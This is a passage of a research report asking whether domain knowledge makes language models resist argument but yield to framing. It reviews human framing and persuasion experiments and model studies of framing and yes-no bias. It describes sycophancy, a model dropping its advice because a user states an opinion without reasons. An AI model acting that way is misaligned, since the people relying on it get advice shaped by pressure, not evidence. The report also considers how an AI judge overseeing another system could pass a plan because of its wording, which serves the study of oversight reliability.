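# Does domain knowledge make language models more vulnerable to framing than to argument?

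## Framing, argument and domain knowledge

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how something is presented rather than by any relevant new fact. Social scientists have documented such effects in people for decades, in surveys, experiments and political campaigns. Researchers now look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because people ask these programs about medicine, money and law. Some experiments on people suggest that those who know more about a subject are harder to argue out of a view but are more affected by how an issue is framed. It is not obvious whether language models should behave this way.

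Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a treatment that a doctor has recommended for a chronic condition. The patient says that the treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a good result, and the model advises going ahead. The patient then objects that the 60% figure comes from a trial that counted only people who finished the course, and that many dropped out because of side effects. If the model withdraws its advice, it has responded to a reason for thinking that the true odds are worse. Now suppose that the patient had raised no objection, but had described the odds as a 40% chance that the treatment will not lead to a good result. If the advice is different in this case, the model has responded to the wording, because the facts are the same.

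*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the rewording, but not the objection, on seven language models, using 240 scenarios from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. Each model had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed between the two wordings in 32.4% of comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The other changes, about 98% of the total, were into or out of "uncertain", so a tester who counted only switches between yes and no would have judged the models stable. Random variation accounts for few of the changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to one wording disagreed about 7% of the time, compared with about 34% for answers to the two wordings.

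### Equivalency frames and emphasis frames

The word "frame" has many meanings, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Psychology of Framing* that no single good definition exists. The most useful division for this report is between equivalency and emphasis, which Druckman (2001) drew in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*.

Equivalency frames are different wordings of the same facts. The best-known pair comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. When respondents read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. A second group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it.

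An emphasis frame stresses one relevant consideration over others. A candidate who talks about the economy rather than foreign affairs invites voters to judge on economic policy. In the treatment case, one version of the patient's question might dwell on relief from pain and another on the monthly hospital visits, though both versions mention both facts. Such frames direct attention to different parts of the situation rather than rewording a single statement.

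What a change of answer means depends on whether the framing rewords the same information or emphasises a different consideration. Druckman appeals to invariance, the principle that preferences must not depend on arbitrary features of a description. Someone who supports an economic programme that yields 95% employment, but opposes it on hearing that it yields 5% unemployment, violates that principle, and nobody can say whether that person is for or against the programme. The same is true of a model whose advice depends on whether it reads "60% will" or "40% will not". In a close case either recommendation may be defensible, but the wording is no reason to prefer one of them. A shift in response to new emphasis can be reasonable, depending on how much weight the newly emphasised consideration deserves.

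Flusberg and colleagues hold that framing effects are generally a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. This could be true even of equivalent wordings. For example, a patient who mentions the 40% chance of failure rather than the 60% chance of success may be worried, and a good adviser would notice. Their view seems right about people, and it is a good reason not to call every shift an error. But it is a weaker defense of a change in the recommendation itself, because the patient's worry doesn't change the odds and an adviser can address it without changing the advice.

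The warning applies more strongly when two wordings are only roughly equivalent. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models the same clinical-trial abstracts and asked either "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?", which is close to a pure change of wording. They also paired "My doctor says X will work for Y" with "My doctor says X won't work for Y". A doctor's opinion is evidence, though weak compared with a set of trials, so a model that answers those two questions differently may be responding partly to the doctor's claim. Experiments on framing often mix changes of wording with changes of evidence in this way, so each pair of wordings needs checking before a change of answer counts as an inconsistency.

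### What an argument changes and what a frame changes

An argument is a reason or piece of evidence that someone offers to change what another person believes. The patient's point about dropouts is an argument. It bears on belief content, which is what someone thinks is true about a consideration, in this case how likely the treatment is to work. Belief importance is the weight that the consideration gets in the overall judgment. Two people can agree on the odds of success and the burden of the hospital visits, and still disagree about the treatment because one of them gives the visits more weight.

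The standard illustration is a rally by a hate group. *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports an experiment in which participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other treated it as a disruption of public order. Viewers of the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. The frames appeared to work by changing how important public order seemed to viewers. A viewer could believe throughout that the Klan had a right to speak and that the rally might turn violent, yet support or oppose the rally depending on which belief they gave more weight. An argument about the same rally would instead change what the viewer believed. For example, police records showing that earlier rallies had ended in injuries would be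 a reason to think violence more likely.

The same three political scientists, Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, built a theory on this separation in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (1997). They contrasted framing with traditional theories of persuasion, which concentrate on belief change, and tested whether framing works differently on more and less sophisticated audiences. If argument and framing affect different parts of a judgment, knowledge could protect one part but not the other.

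Other researchers argue that an issue frame can also change what people believe. Someone who watches a story full of police barriers may come away thinking that violence is more likely, not only that it matters more. Something similar may happen in models. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested rated the proposed action as riskier under the "will not" wording, by an average of 0.285 points on a five-point scale, although the stated odds were identical. The scale came without detailed definitions, so the ratings could reflect a higher estimate of the danger, greater weight on it, or both. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask the model for its estimate of the danger as well as its recommendation.

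### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text and produces its answer one small piece at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that govern this computation, until its predictions fit a vast body of text. The weights also come to hold much factual information, which Augenstein (2026) calls parametric knowledge in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. In practice, this is what the model can answer without help from the prompt, and it is what we mean when we say that a model "knows" something.

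The context is the text that the model has in front of it when it answers: the question, any accompanying documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model draws on both this context and its parametric knowledge, and a knowledge conflict occurs when the two contradict each other. Augenstein also describes conflicts inside the weights, which arise when the training text contradicted itself, but the term here covers only contradictions between weights and context. Suppose that a model, asked without any documents, puts the treatment's success rate at 60%, and the patient then pastes in a web page that gives the rate as 20%. The page might report a newer and better trial, or it might be an advertisement for a rival product. No general rule settles whether the model should rely on the page or its weights, and Augenstein writes that researchers have done too little work on when context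 should override parametric knowledge.

Sometimes the contrary text is only the user's opinion. Sycophancy means giving a user's stated view more weight than its support warrants. A model is sycophantic if it drops its recommendation because a patient writes "I'm certain this treatment is useless" and offers no reason. If it drops the recommendation because of the dropout problem in the trial, it does what a good adviser would do. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) similarly distinguishes revisions that follow new evidence or a compelling argument from those that follow only the user's expression of certainty. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that a revision should be judged by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer proves correct, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion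 can be true.

Sycophancy therefore overlaps with both argument and framing. A user's bare opinion is a claim about what is true, even if poorly supported, while how confidently the user words it is framing. An experiment that changes the opinion and the tone together cannot show which one changed the model's answer.

Domain knowledge is what a person or model knows about a subject, measured separately from how firmly they hold any one opinion on it. To measure a model's knowledge of lung disease, for example, researchers could ask it questions about the subject without giving it documents, leaving out the treatment under dispute. Measuring the two separately matters because confidence can be mistaken for knowledge. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that assigns a higher probability to its own answer may shift less in response to any contradicting claim, whoever makes it. Such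 a model could be badly informed about the rest of the field. If researchers used its confidence in the disputed answer to measure its knowledge, they would find almost by definition that knowledge protects against argument.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis has two parts:

- The more a model knows about a subject, the less its answers move under argument.
- The more a model knows about a subject, the more its answers move under framing.

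Domain knowledge could plausibly make a model less vulnerable to argument but more vulnerable to framing. A well-informed reader has the facts to rebut a bad argument, and a model with the relevant facts in its weights might likewise produce an answer that withstands the objection. Framing supposedly makes the same knowledge a liability. When a description of a rally emphasizes public order, someone who knows a lot about rallies, policing and crowd violence has more relevant knowledge for the frame to draw on than someone who has never thought about them.

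A weaker version of the hypothesis holds that knowledge protects against both argument and framing, but less against framing. The simplest measure of movement is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after a challenge, a contrary claim or a rewording. Suppose a poorly informed model has a flip rate of 40% under argument and 20% under reframing. If a well-informed model's rates were 10% and 30%, both parts of the original hypothesis would hold. If they were 10% and 15%, only the weaker version would hold, since knowledge would have cut flips under argument by three-quarters and flips under reframing by one-quarter. In both cases the well-informed model flips more often under reframing than under argument, but a feebler argument or a more heavy-handed rewording could produce that gap in any model, so the test is how each rate changes as knowledge grows.

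Flip rates also miss changes in probability that don't change the model's answer. If a rewording lowers the probability of "recommend" from 80% to 60%, the answer has not flipped. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to that of its alternative, capture this shift. In this example, they fall from about 1.4 to about 0.4, using natural logarithms.

The account of framing fits emphasis frames much better than equivalency frames. "40% will not" doesn't raise any consideration that medical training would add to, and seeing that it matches "60% will" takes arithmetic, not medical knowledge. Medical knowledge might therefore make no difference to this kind of framing. At least one study suggests that it does not remove the effect in people. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) found that 424 physicians, like the patients and graduate students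 also tested, were more likely to favour surgery over radiation when the odds were given as a chance of living rather than a chance of dying. Zhang and colleagues did not measure what each model knew about the fields in question, and their results also bear only on the framing half of the hypothesis.

The answer matters for AI-assisted oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems by finding errors or deciding disputes. Much of this work falls to AI judges, which are language models that grade or check another system's work. An obvious way to test a judge is to give it a correct answer, follow with a series of false rebuttals, and see whether it changes its mind. Even if it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because Shapira and colleagues found that models that deferred less to users also tended to revise less when a reliable source contradicted them. And if the hypothesis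 is right, a knowledgeable judge that withstands every rebuttal may look more reliable than it is. Suppose such a judge reviews treatment plans from another medical system, which reports a 90% chance of no complications instead of a 10% chance of complications. The judge may pass a plan it would have questioned under the other wording, and a search for false statements in the report would find none.

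## Experiments on people: knowledge, persuasion and framing

Experiments on people support the hypothesis's claim about argument more firmly than its claim about framing. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) measured what 120 psychology students could recall about preserving the environment, then gave them reasons to care less about it.

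In the first session, students had two minutes to list facts and characteristics they believed true of environmental preservation, and another two minutes to list occasions when they had acted on the issue. The researchers added the two counts and divided the students into groups with fewer than four items, four to six, and more than six. A week or two later, each student read a made-up interview with a biology graduate student who was lukewarm about preservation. In some versions he gave strong arguments, such as that environmental regulations increase unemployment, and drew on credible sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. In others he gave weak arguments, such as that a third world war would leave no future generations to enjoy the environment. Each argument had a long form of about 160 words and a short form about half as long, with essentially the same information.

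Students gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavourable). The average was 2.18 before the interview and 4.21 after it. The table averages the final opinions that Wood and colleagues reported for each version, adjusted for each student's initial opinion. Higher numbers mean the interview moved students further.

| Items recalled | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Long version | Short version |
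|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| More than 6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Students who recalled more changed their views less overall, as the hypothesis predicts. But almost all of the difference came from the weak arguments, which barely moved the best-informed students. The strong arguments moved them nearly as far as they moved the worst-informed. Knowledge seems to have helped students tell good arguments from bad ones. Only 8 to 14 students at each level of recall read each version, so the individual averages are rough. Weak arguments appeared to move the least-informed students more than strong ones did, but that difference was not statistically significant.

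The effect of length fits poorly with the other half of the hypothesis, that knowledge makes people more vulnerable to framing. Lengthening an argument without adding information changes only its presentation, so an effect of length is close to a framing effect as defined here. The least-informed students' opinions differed by about 1.5 points between the long and short versions, compared with 0.1 for the best-informed. Wood and colleagues suggest that people who can't evaluate an argument fall back on a rule of thumb, such as that a long argument is probably a strong one. The decline in this effect with knowledge was only marginally significant, but there was no sign that knowledge made students more sensitive to presentation.

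The measure of knowledge is also a problem. Students listed what they believed, whether or not it was true, and the number of their own past actions predicted resistance better than the number of beliefs. Someone who recycles, cycles to work and volunteers at a nature reserve may be well informed but is also committed. In a pretest, people who recalled more about the topic also tended to rate it as more involving, with a correlation of 0.51. How much students recalled about a different topic, psychological research, did not predict how far they moved on the environment, so good memory or general intelligence alone doesn't explain the result. But it may partly reflect how much the students cared, and measuring knowledge without assigning it can't fully rule that out.

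Biek, Wood and Chaiken (1996), in *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes*, found that people's knowledge can support either biased or objective processing. Depending on their motivation, people can use the same facts to check a claim fairly or to find fault with an unwelcome one. This makes resistance to argument hard to interpret when a study reports nothing else. For example, a doctor who rejects a bad criticism of a treatment and a doctor who explains away a good one both keep their original view, and both may draw on real expertise.

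### Receiving a message and rejecting it

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of why the relation between knowledge and persuasion need not be a straight line. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that a message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it, which means both encountering and understanding it, and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They are also better at recognising when a message conflicts with their values, and so at rejecting it. The chance of a change is therefore a product:

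chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

As an invented example, suppose that people with low political awareness have a 20% chance of receiving a message that runs against their values, and an 80% chance of accepting it if they do. For people with medium awareness the chances are 60% and 50%, and for people with high awareness they are 90% and 10%. Then 16% of the least aware change their minds, 30% of the middle group, and 9% of the most aware. The middle group changes most because its members are more likely to receive the message than the least aware and less able to reject it than the most aware.

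In an experiment, everyone reads the message. If they all also understand it, the first term is close to 100% for everybody, and only acceptance varies. The figures then become 80%, 50% and 10%, a steady decline like the one Wood and colleagues found. A language model is in a similar position because the argument is always in its context, but a weak model may misunderstand a technical argument that a stronger one would follow. If so, the relation between knowledge and movement could be hump-shaped in models too, and a comparison of only two models might show knowledge increasing or decreasing vulnerability, depending on which two the researcher picked.

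In Zaller's account, knowledge helps people reject messages that conflict with their values but protects them much less against messages that suit them. A well-informed conservative who resists liberal arguments may still be quite easy to persuade with a poor conservative one. The finding in humans is that knowledge makes people harder to argue out of a view, which does not imply that it makes them harder to persuade in general.

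### Framing as a change of weights

Zaller thought that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind. The theory of framing that Nelson, Oxley and Clawson set out in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* has a similar starting point. A person's attitude depends on several considerations, each with its own weight, and a frame changes the weights. With two considerations:

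attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂

The values v₁ and v₂ represent belief content, which is how strongly the person thinks each consideration counts for or against the issue. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent belief importance, which is how much each consideration matters to the person's overall judgment.

Suppose that a viewer in the experiment on tolerance for the Ku Klux Klan thinks that free speech counts in favour of allowing the rally (+4) and that the risk of disorder counts against it (−4), and gives each a weight of 0.5. The viewer's attitude is 0. A news story about free speech raises the weight on speech to 0.7 and lowers the weight on order to 0.3, which moves the attitude to 2.8 − 1.2 = +1.6. A story about public order does the reverse and gives −1.6. The two resulting attitudes differ by 3.2 points, though the viewer's beliefs about the rally have not changed. An argument changes the values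 instead. If police records persuade the viewer that the danger is greater than expected, the value for order might drop from −4 to −6, and with equal weights the attitude falls from 0 to −1.

Another viewer might have the same opinion about free speech but never have thought about disorder at rallies, so the second value is 0. The free-speech story then gives 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and the public-order story gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The gap between the stories is 1.6 points, half what it was before. In general, the gap is the change in weight multiplied by the difference between the two values. Someone with no relevant beliefs has nothing to reweight and would not move at all. This is why one would expect framing to work better on people who know more.

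The prediction depends on a frame teaching people nothing. But a story about public order will usually explain why rallies are dangerous, and a viewer who had never considered this may learn it. Suppose the story gives the uninformed viewer the same value of −4 that the informed viewer already held. The uninformed viewer's attitude is then 1.2 − 2.8 = −1.6 after the public-order story and still +2.8 after the free-speech story. The gap has grown to 4.4 points, more than the informed viewer's 3.2. Under the same equation, then, either viewer can be the more susceptible one, depending on whether the frame supplies the consideration or only draws attention to it.

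Nelson, Oxley and Clawson's experiment supported their distinction between framing and persuasion. Political scientists usually cite it for finding that frames moved better-informed participants more than less-informed ones, which supports the second half of the hypothesis for emphasis frames. This finding does not establish that informed people are more easily misled. Druckman reviewed the research on framing a few years later and found isolated cases of incompetence among citizens, but concluded that they mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

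### The campaign-finance experiment

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson reported the most detailed evidence for the framing half of the hypothesis in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article about US campaign finance reform, which would limit money in elections. One version presented reform as a free speech issue, because limits on political spending can restrict political expression. The other focused on special interests, because donors may gain influence over politicians. Participants then rated their support for reform on a seven-point scale.

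Besides knowledge, Druckman and Nelson measured "need to evaluate", the tendency to form opinions. They expected people with a high need to evaluate to be harder to influence because they were more likely to already have an opinion on campaign finance.

Their analysis of 145 people estimated how much the frame changed support, and how this depended on the two traits. Each trait counted as 0 for people who scored low and 1 for people who scored high. The coefficient for the frame was 1.11, the coefficient for frame × knowledge was +0.93, and the coefficient for frame × need to evaluate was −1.65. The effect of the frame for any group is therefore:

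effect of frame = 1.11 + 0.93 × knowledge − 1.65 × need to evaluate

| Knowledge | Need to evaluate | Calculation | Effect in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| High | Low | 1.11 + 0.93 | 2.04 |
| Low | High | 1.11 − 1.65 | −0.54 |
| High | High | 1.11 + 0.93 − 1.65 | 0.39 |

Among people with a low need to evaluate, meaning those who do not habitually form opinions, the frame moved the knowledgeable by about two points, a third of the scale's range, and the less knowledgeable by about half as much. It had much less effect on knowledgeable people with a high need to evaluate. The estimate for less knowledgeable people with a high need to evaluate was negative, but it is the sum of two estimates and carries the uncertainty of both, so it is not evidence that the frame backfired.

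This human experiment comes closest to testing the second half of the hypothesis, but its result is fragile. Druckman and Nelson used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. That is defensible when theory makes a firm prediction, but earlier studies of knowledge and framing had found effects in both directions. The results were also weaker when the researchers used the full range of scores on each trait instead of dividing people into high and low groups. The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the equation forces knowledge to add the same amount, 0.93, in both halves, and the match could be mistaken for two separate findings.

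The effect of knowledge also vanished when they left need to evaluate out of the analysis. Their theory can explain this if knowledgeable people are also more likely to form opinions habitually, because comparing them with everyone else then mixes a trait that increases framing effects with one that reduces them. For the two to cancel completely, the share of people with a high need to evaluate would have to be 56 percentage points higher among the knowledgeable (0.93 divided by 1.65 is 0.56). That is a very large difference, so it seems more likely that the estimate shrank by a smaller amount and became indistinguishable from noise, which can easily happen with 145 people.

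### Conflicting results and prior opinions

Other researchers found that frames have more influence on people who know less. Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders (1990) varied how a survey described the case against affirmative action and found larger effects among less-informed white respondents. Donald Haider-Markel and Mark Joslyn (2001) reached a similar conclusion with frames about gun policy. However, William Jacoby (2000) found that framing questions about government spending affected people throughout the public, with no sign that knowledge made a difference. Across these studies and the campaign-finance experiment, knowledge variously increased framing effects, reduced them or left them unchanged.

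Druckman and Nelson propose that prior opinions, rather than knowledge, protect people from framing. Knowledge helps people understand a frame and supplies the considerations it appeals to. But people who know a lot about an issue usually have an opinion on it, and a firm opinion leaves less for the frame to change. A study that doesn't account for prior opinions measures both effects together, so knowledge can appear to either increase or decrease susceptibility to framing.

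This could account for the pattern across topics. Affirmative action and gun control are such familiar disputes in American politics that well-informed people are likely to have made up their minds about them. Campaign finance is a drier subject, and a person could know the rules without having taken a side. The explanation is plausible, but the campaign-finance experiment tests it only indirectly, because it uses a general habit of forming opinions as a stand-in for having an opinion on this issue. A better test would ask people for their opinions well before showing them a frame, measure their knowledge with separate factual questions, and include enough people who are knowledgeable but undecided. Such people may be rare, so models could be easier to study in this respect if researchers can find something in a model that corresponds to a prior opinion.

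A second possible explanation follows from the weighted sum. Frames that teach people something should have more effect on those who didn't already know it, and frames that only remind them should have more effect on those who did. The studies used different materials, and some frames may have taught people more than others. This explanation and the one about prior opinions may both be right.

### Experts and equivalent wordings

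The studies described so far used emphasis frames. The theory of weights gives no reason to expect informed people to be more susceptible to equivalency frames, but one study found that professionals were. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave 36 intelligence agents, along with college students and other adults, 30 choices between a sure option and a gamble, described in terms of gains or losses. The wording affected the agents' choices more than the students', and the agents were more confident in their choices.

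The researchers had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information in several forms at once. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) explain how the theory applies to the disease problem, where the sure option is described either as 200 of 600 people being saved or as 400 dying. The verbatim form consists of the exact numbers and simple calculations on them. In this form the options are equal, because a one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Another form, a rough comparison of more and less, favors neither option, since one offers a better chance and the other a better outcome. The simplest form, the categorical gist, keeps only the difference between something and nothing. In terms of gains, the choice is between saving some people and either saving some or saving none,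 so the sure option looks better. In terms of losses, it is between some people dying and either some or none dying, so the gamble looks better.

On this theory, experience teaches professionals to rely on the gist of a situation rather than its details, which usually helps them but makes their choices inconsistent in framing problems. Some independent evidence supports the theory. Deleting the part of the gamble in which no one is saved doesn't change the expected number of lives saved, but it removes the contrast between saving some people and saving none, and people then often become indifferent between the options. In the study of agents, students appeared as biased as the agents on a version of the problems designed to test the theory.

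The agents differed from the students in age, occupation and experience of risky decisions, so their larger framing effect cannot be attributed to knowledge of any subject. The study of accountants comes closer to testing domain knowledge. It compared 259 certified public accountants, with an average of 11 years in practice, with 648 college students. Accountants work with numbers, and their training covers expected value and theories of rational choice. Each participant answered one problem about a disease and one about business, with one described as gains and the other as losses. If domain knowledge protects people from framing, the accountants should have been less affected by it on the business problems.

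Framing affected accountants about as much as students. Students chose the gamble 29.6% of the time when the problem described gains and 64.5% when it described losses, a difference of 35 percentage points. Accountants took more risks under both wordings, choosing the gamble 42.4% and 78.3% of the time, but the difference was similar, at 36 points. Both groups showed slightly smaller framing effects on the business problems than on the disease problems, and the reduction was no larger for the accountants. About half of the accountants were consistent, choosing either the sure option twice or the gamble twice. Of the rest, 113 followed the usual pattern of choosing the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses, and 20 did the opposite.

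This is fairly convincing evidence that knowledge of accounting neither protected the accountants from a rewording in their own field nor made them more vulnerable to it. The study didn't test whether they were harder to argue out of a mistaken view about business. If they were, something close to the weaker version of the hypothesis would hold for them. The accountants were somewhat more confident than the students in their answers to the framing problems, averaging 3.33 on a five-point scale against 3.09, so neither they nor anyone relying on them could have told from their confidence that the wording had influenced them.

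Reyna and colleagues also gave both groups the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. One is to find the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The answer is five cents, but many people say ten.) Among students, the difference between the loss and gain wordings rose from 19 percentage points for those who solved no puzzles to 44 for those who solved all three. If careless thinking caused framing effects, the difference should have shrunk. Accountants showed no clear trend, with differences of 33, 30, 56 and 25 points as scores rose from zero to three. The puzzles test a general skill rather than domain knowledge, but the results make it harder to argue that more careful people would not have been affected.

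Numeracy may still change how framing works. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin used five variants of the disease problem and asked people to rate the sure option and the gamble separately as well as choose between them. Among less numerate people, the wording had a large effect on choices beyond what their ratings explained. That seems to conflict with the study of accountants. The two results can be reconciled if wording changes how attractive each option seems to numerate people, because their choices would then follow from their ratings and still depend on the wording. The conflict is a good reason not to rely heavily on the accountants alone, since occupation is a cruder measure of numeracy than a test.

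### Experts who disagree about values

Emphasis frames affect experts in a different way, which depends on their values, so researchers can easily miss the effect if they look only at averages. In *Finding the Right Value*, Amelia Andrews and colleagues studied professional farmers' interest in no-till agriculture, which means planting without ploughing first. Farmers know this particular decision in detail, which is a more demanding standard of expertise than doing well on a political quiz. The researchers expected a frame to be especially influential when it fitted a farmer's values, and to push the farmer the other way when it did not. The effect of a frame on interest in no-till depended on a farmer's environmental values, above all when the frame was new to farmers.

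Andrews (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Enlightening Experts*, a dissertation based on interviews and field experiments with farmers. Issue frames may not have influenced the experts independently, but they could still have a substantial effect. The effect could be positive, negative or absent, depending on how an expert interpreted the values behind a new frame.

The weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a frame increases the weight on the environment by 0.3. A farmer who thinks the environmental side of no-till counts strongly in its favour, with a value of +3, becomes 0.9 points more interested, while one who distrusts environmental appeals and gives that side a value of −3 becomes 0.9 points less interested. Their average interest does not change, so a researcher who compared only the average under each frame would report that experts resist framing.

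This might explain some of the conflicting results on knowledge. If informed people hold stronger and more varied views about the consideration that a frame emphasises, frames could move them further as individuals but less as a group. The studies of farmers support the first part of this explanation, but they cannot show that experts move more than novices because they did not compare farmers with people who know little about farming. Andrews argues that the results cast doubt on how framing research measures expertise. A general test of political knowledge may not identify the people who can readily think of the relevant considerations.

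### Familiar topics and false claims

A recent experiment appears to support the framing half of the hypothesis directly. For *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) created FrameRef, a dataset of short factual claims that a language model rewrote in five styles. The styles attribute the claim to an unnamed authority, present it as widely accepted, use emotional language, use sensational language, or associate the claim with high status. To check that the styles affect people, the researchers asked 120 participants to judge 40 claims, half of them true, in their original or rewritten forms. Each participant judged 20 items without looking anything up, and rated their familiarity with each topic from 1 to 5.

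The style affected how often participants accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. When De Lima and colleagues divided the judgments by familiarity, they found framing effects only where familiarity was high. At low familiarity, participants accepted false claims about half the time in every style, as they would by guessing. At high familiarity, they accepted emotional and high-status versions significantly more often than chance, and they were more confident too. These results appear to show that people who knew more were more vulnerable to framing.

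But people who were highly familiar with a topic accepted 66% of the false claims in their original wording, without any framing, compared with 52% at low familiarity. The 66% was also significantly above chance. Familiarity seems to have made participants more willing to call any claim true, which would explain why their accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones at low familiarity, but 53 points higher at high familiarity. To show that familiarity strengthens the effect of framing, the researchers would need to compare each style with the original wording at the same level of familiarity, then test whether the difference grows as familiarity rises. They instead compared each style with chance. Even at high familiarity, the authoritative and sensational versions did not differ significantly from chance, although the original wording did. This is hard to reconcile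 with the idea that framing in general made familiar people more credulous.

Participants also rated their own familiarity, and people who accept two-thirds of the false claims on a topic do not know it well. The experiment probably measured the feeling of knowing, which is closer to confidence than to domain knowledge. And an authoritative style is not pure framing, because an expert's agreement is some evidence for a claim, though weak. The result therefore only slightly supports the hypothesis, but a version with a factual test of participants' knowledge and the right comparison would be worth running.

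### Competing frames

Most of these experiments gave each person a single frame, but outside the laboratory people often hear more than one. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, some participants discussed campaign finance in small groups after reading articles that emphasized either free speech or special interests. The framing effect survived the discussion when everyone in a group had read the same version, but disappeared when the group included readers of both. The articles had initially influenced people in the mixed groups as much as anyone else, and hearing the other emphasis from fellow participants was enough to undo the effect.

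*Real, but Limited* (2022), by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, combined 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had moderate effects on people's attitudes overall, but small effects when people were exposed to competing frames. This fits the weighted sum, since a frame that raises the weight on free speech and another that raises the weight on special interests should largely cancel. In the campaign-finance experiment, a frame moved knowledgeable people by an estimated two points. That estimate is uncertain, and it applies only to people who have read one side's article and nothing else. It doesn't show whether knowledge still makes a difference when both frames are present. Knowledgeable people might do better there, since they are more likely to think of the missing side without help.

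## How the hypothesis can be stated and tested for a model

To test the hypothesis on a language model, researchers need to know how the model leans before anyone tries to influence it, and how far a frame or an argument then moves it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a formula that covers the leaning and the frame:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability that the model endorses the first of two courses of action. The leaning, θ, is positive if the model favours that course and negative if it favours the other. One wording adds the frame's push, m, to the leaning, and the opposite wording subtracts it. The decisiveness, s, sets how sharply the answer depends on the leaning. If s is small, the model switches abruptly from rejecting the course to endorsing it as its leaning crosses zero, and if s is large, the probability changes gradually. The logistic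 function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

In log-odds the formula is (θ ± m)/s, so the two wordings differ by 2m/s whatever the model's leaning. The difference in probability is large when the model's probability is near 50% and very small when it is near 0% or 100%.

### The study of yes-no bias

Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several models ran at more than one reasoning setting, making 23 configurations, and there were 1.35 million trials in total. In each dilemma, one course of action did harm or broke a moral rule for the greater good, and the other kept to the rule. To estimate θ without a yes-no question, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, in 24 versions, and subtracted one average rating from the other. The models also answered yes-no questions. Some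 asked whether they approved of a course and others asked whether they opposed it, and the order of "yes" and "no" also varied. A model with a coherent view that says yes to "approve" should say no to "oppose".

These pairs are close to equivalency frames, so the study bears on the framing half of the hypothesis, though it did not measure what the models knew.

Every configuration showed at least one bias that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 of the 23 still did under a stricter test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna had an overall bias of only −0.08, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B. That figure fell to 0.13,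 which Huang could not distinguish from zero, when he reversed the question by changing all of it rather than only the verb.

The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, as the formula predicts, so a small average bias can have different causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, so a push from the wording would have been easy to detect, but its estimated m was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three. Its average bias was also near zero, but according to the fitted formula, the wording exerted two large pushes in opposite directions, which had little visible effect on the other dilemmas because the model had strong preferences there.

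Huang also used the formula to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The predicted average bias toward "no" was close to the observed one (0.44 versus 0.49), but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20.

### Adding an argument

Huang's formula has no term for an argument, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that an argument against the course lowers the leaning by a:

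P = σ((θ − a ± m)/s)

The table shows what this implies when s = 1, for a frame of m = 1 and an argument of a = 2. (Huang's θ cannot exceed 1, so a leaning of 3 here corresponds to, say, θ = 0.9 with s = 0.3.)

| Leaning | Neutral wording | Favourable frame | Unfavourable frame | Gap between frames | After the argument | Drop from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
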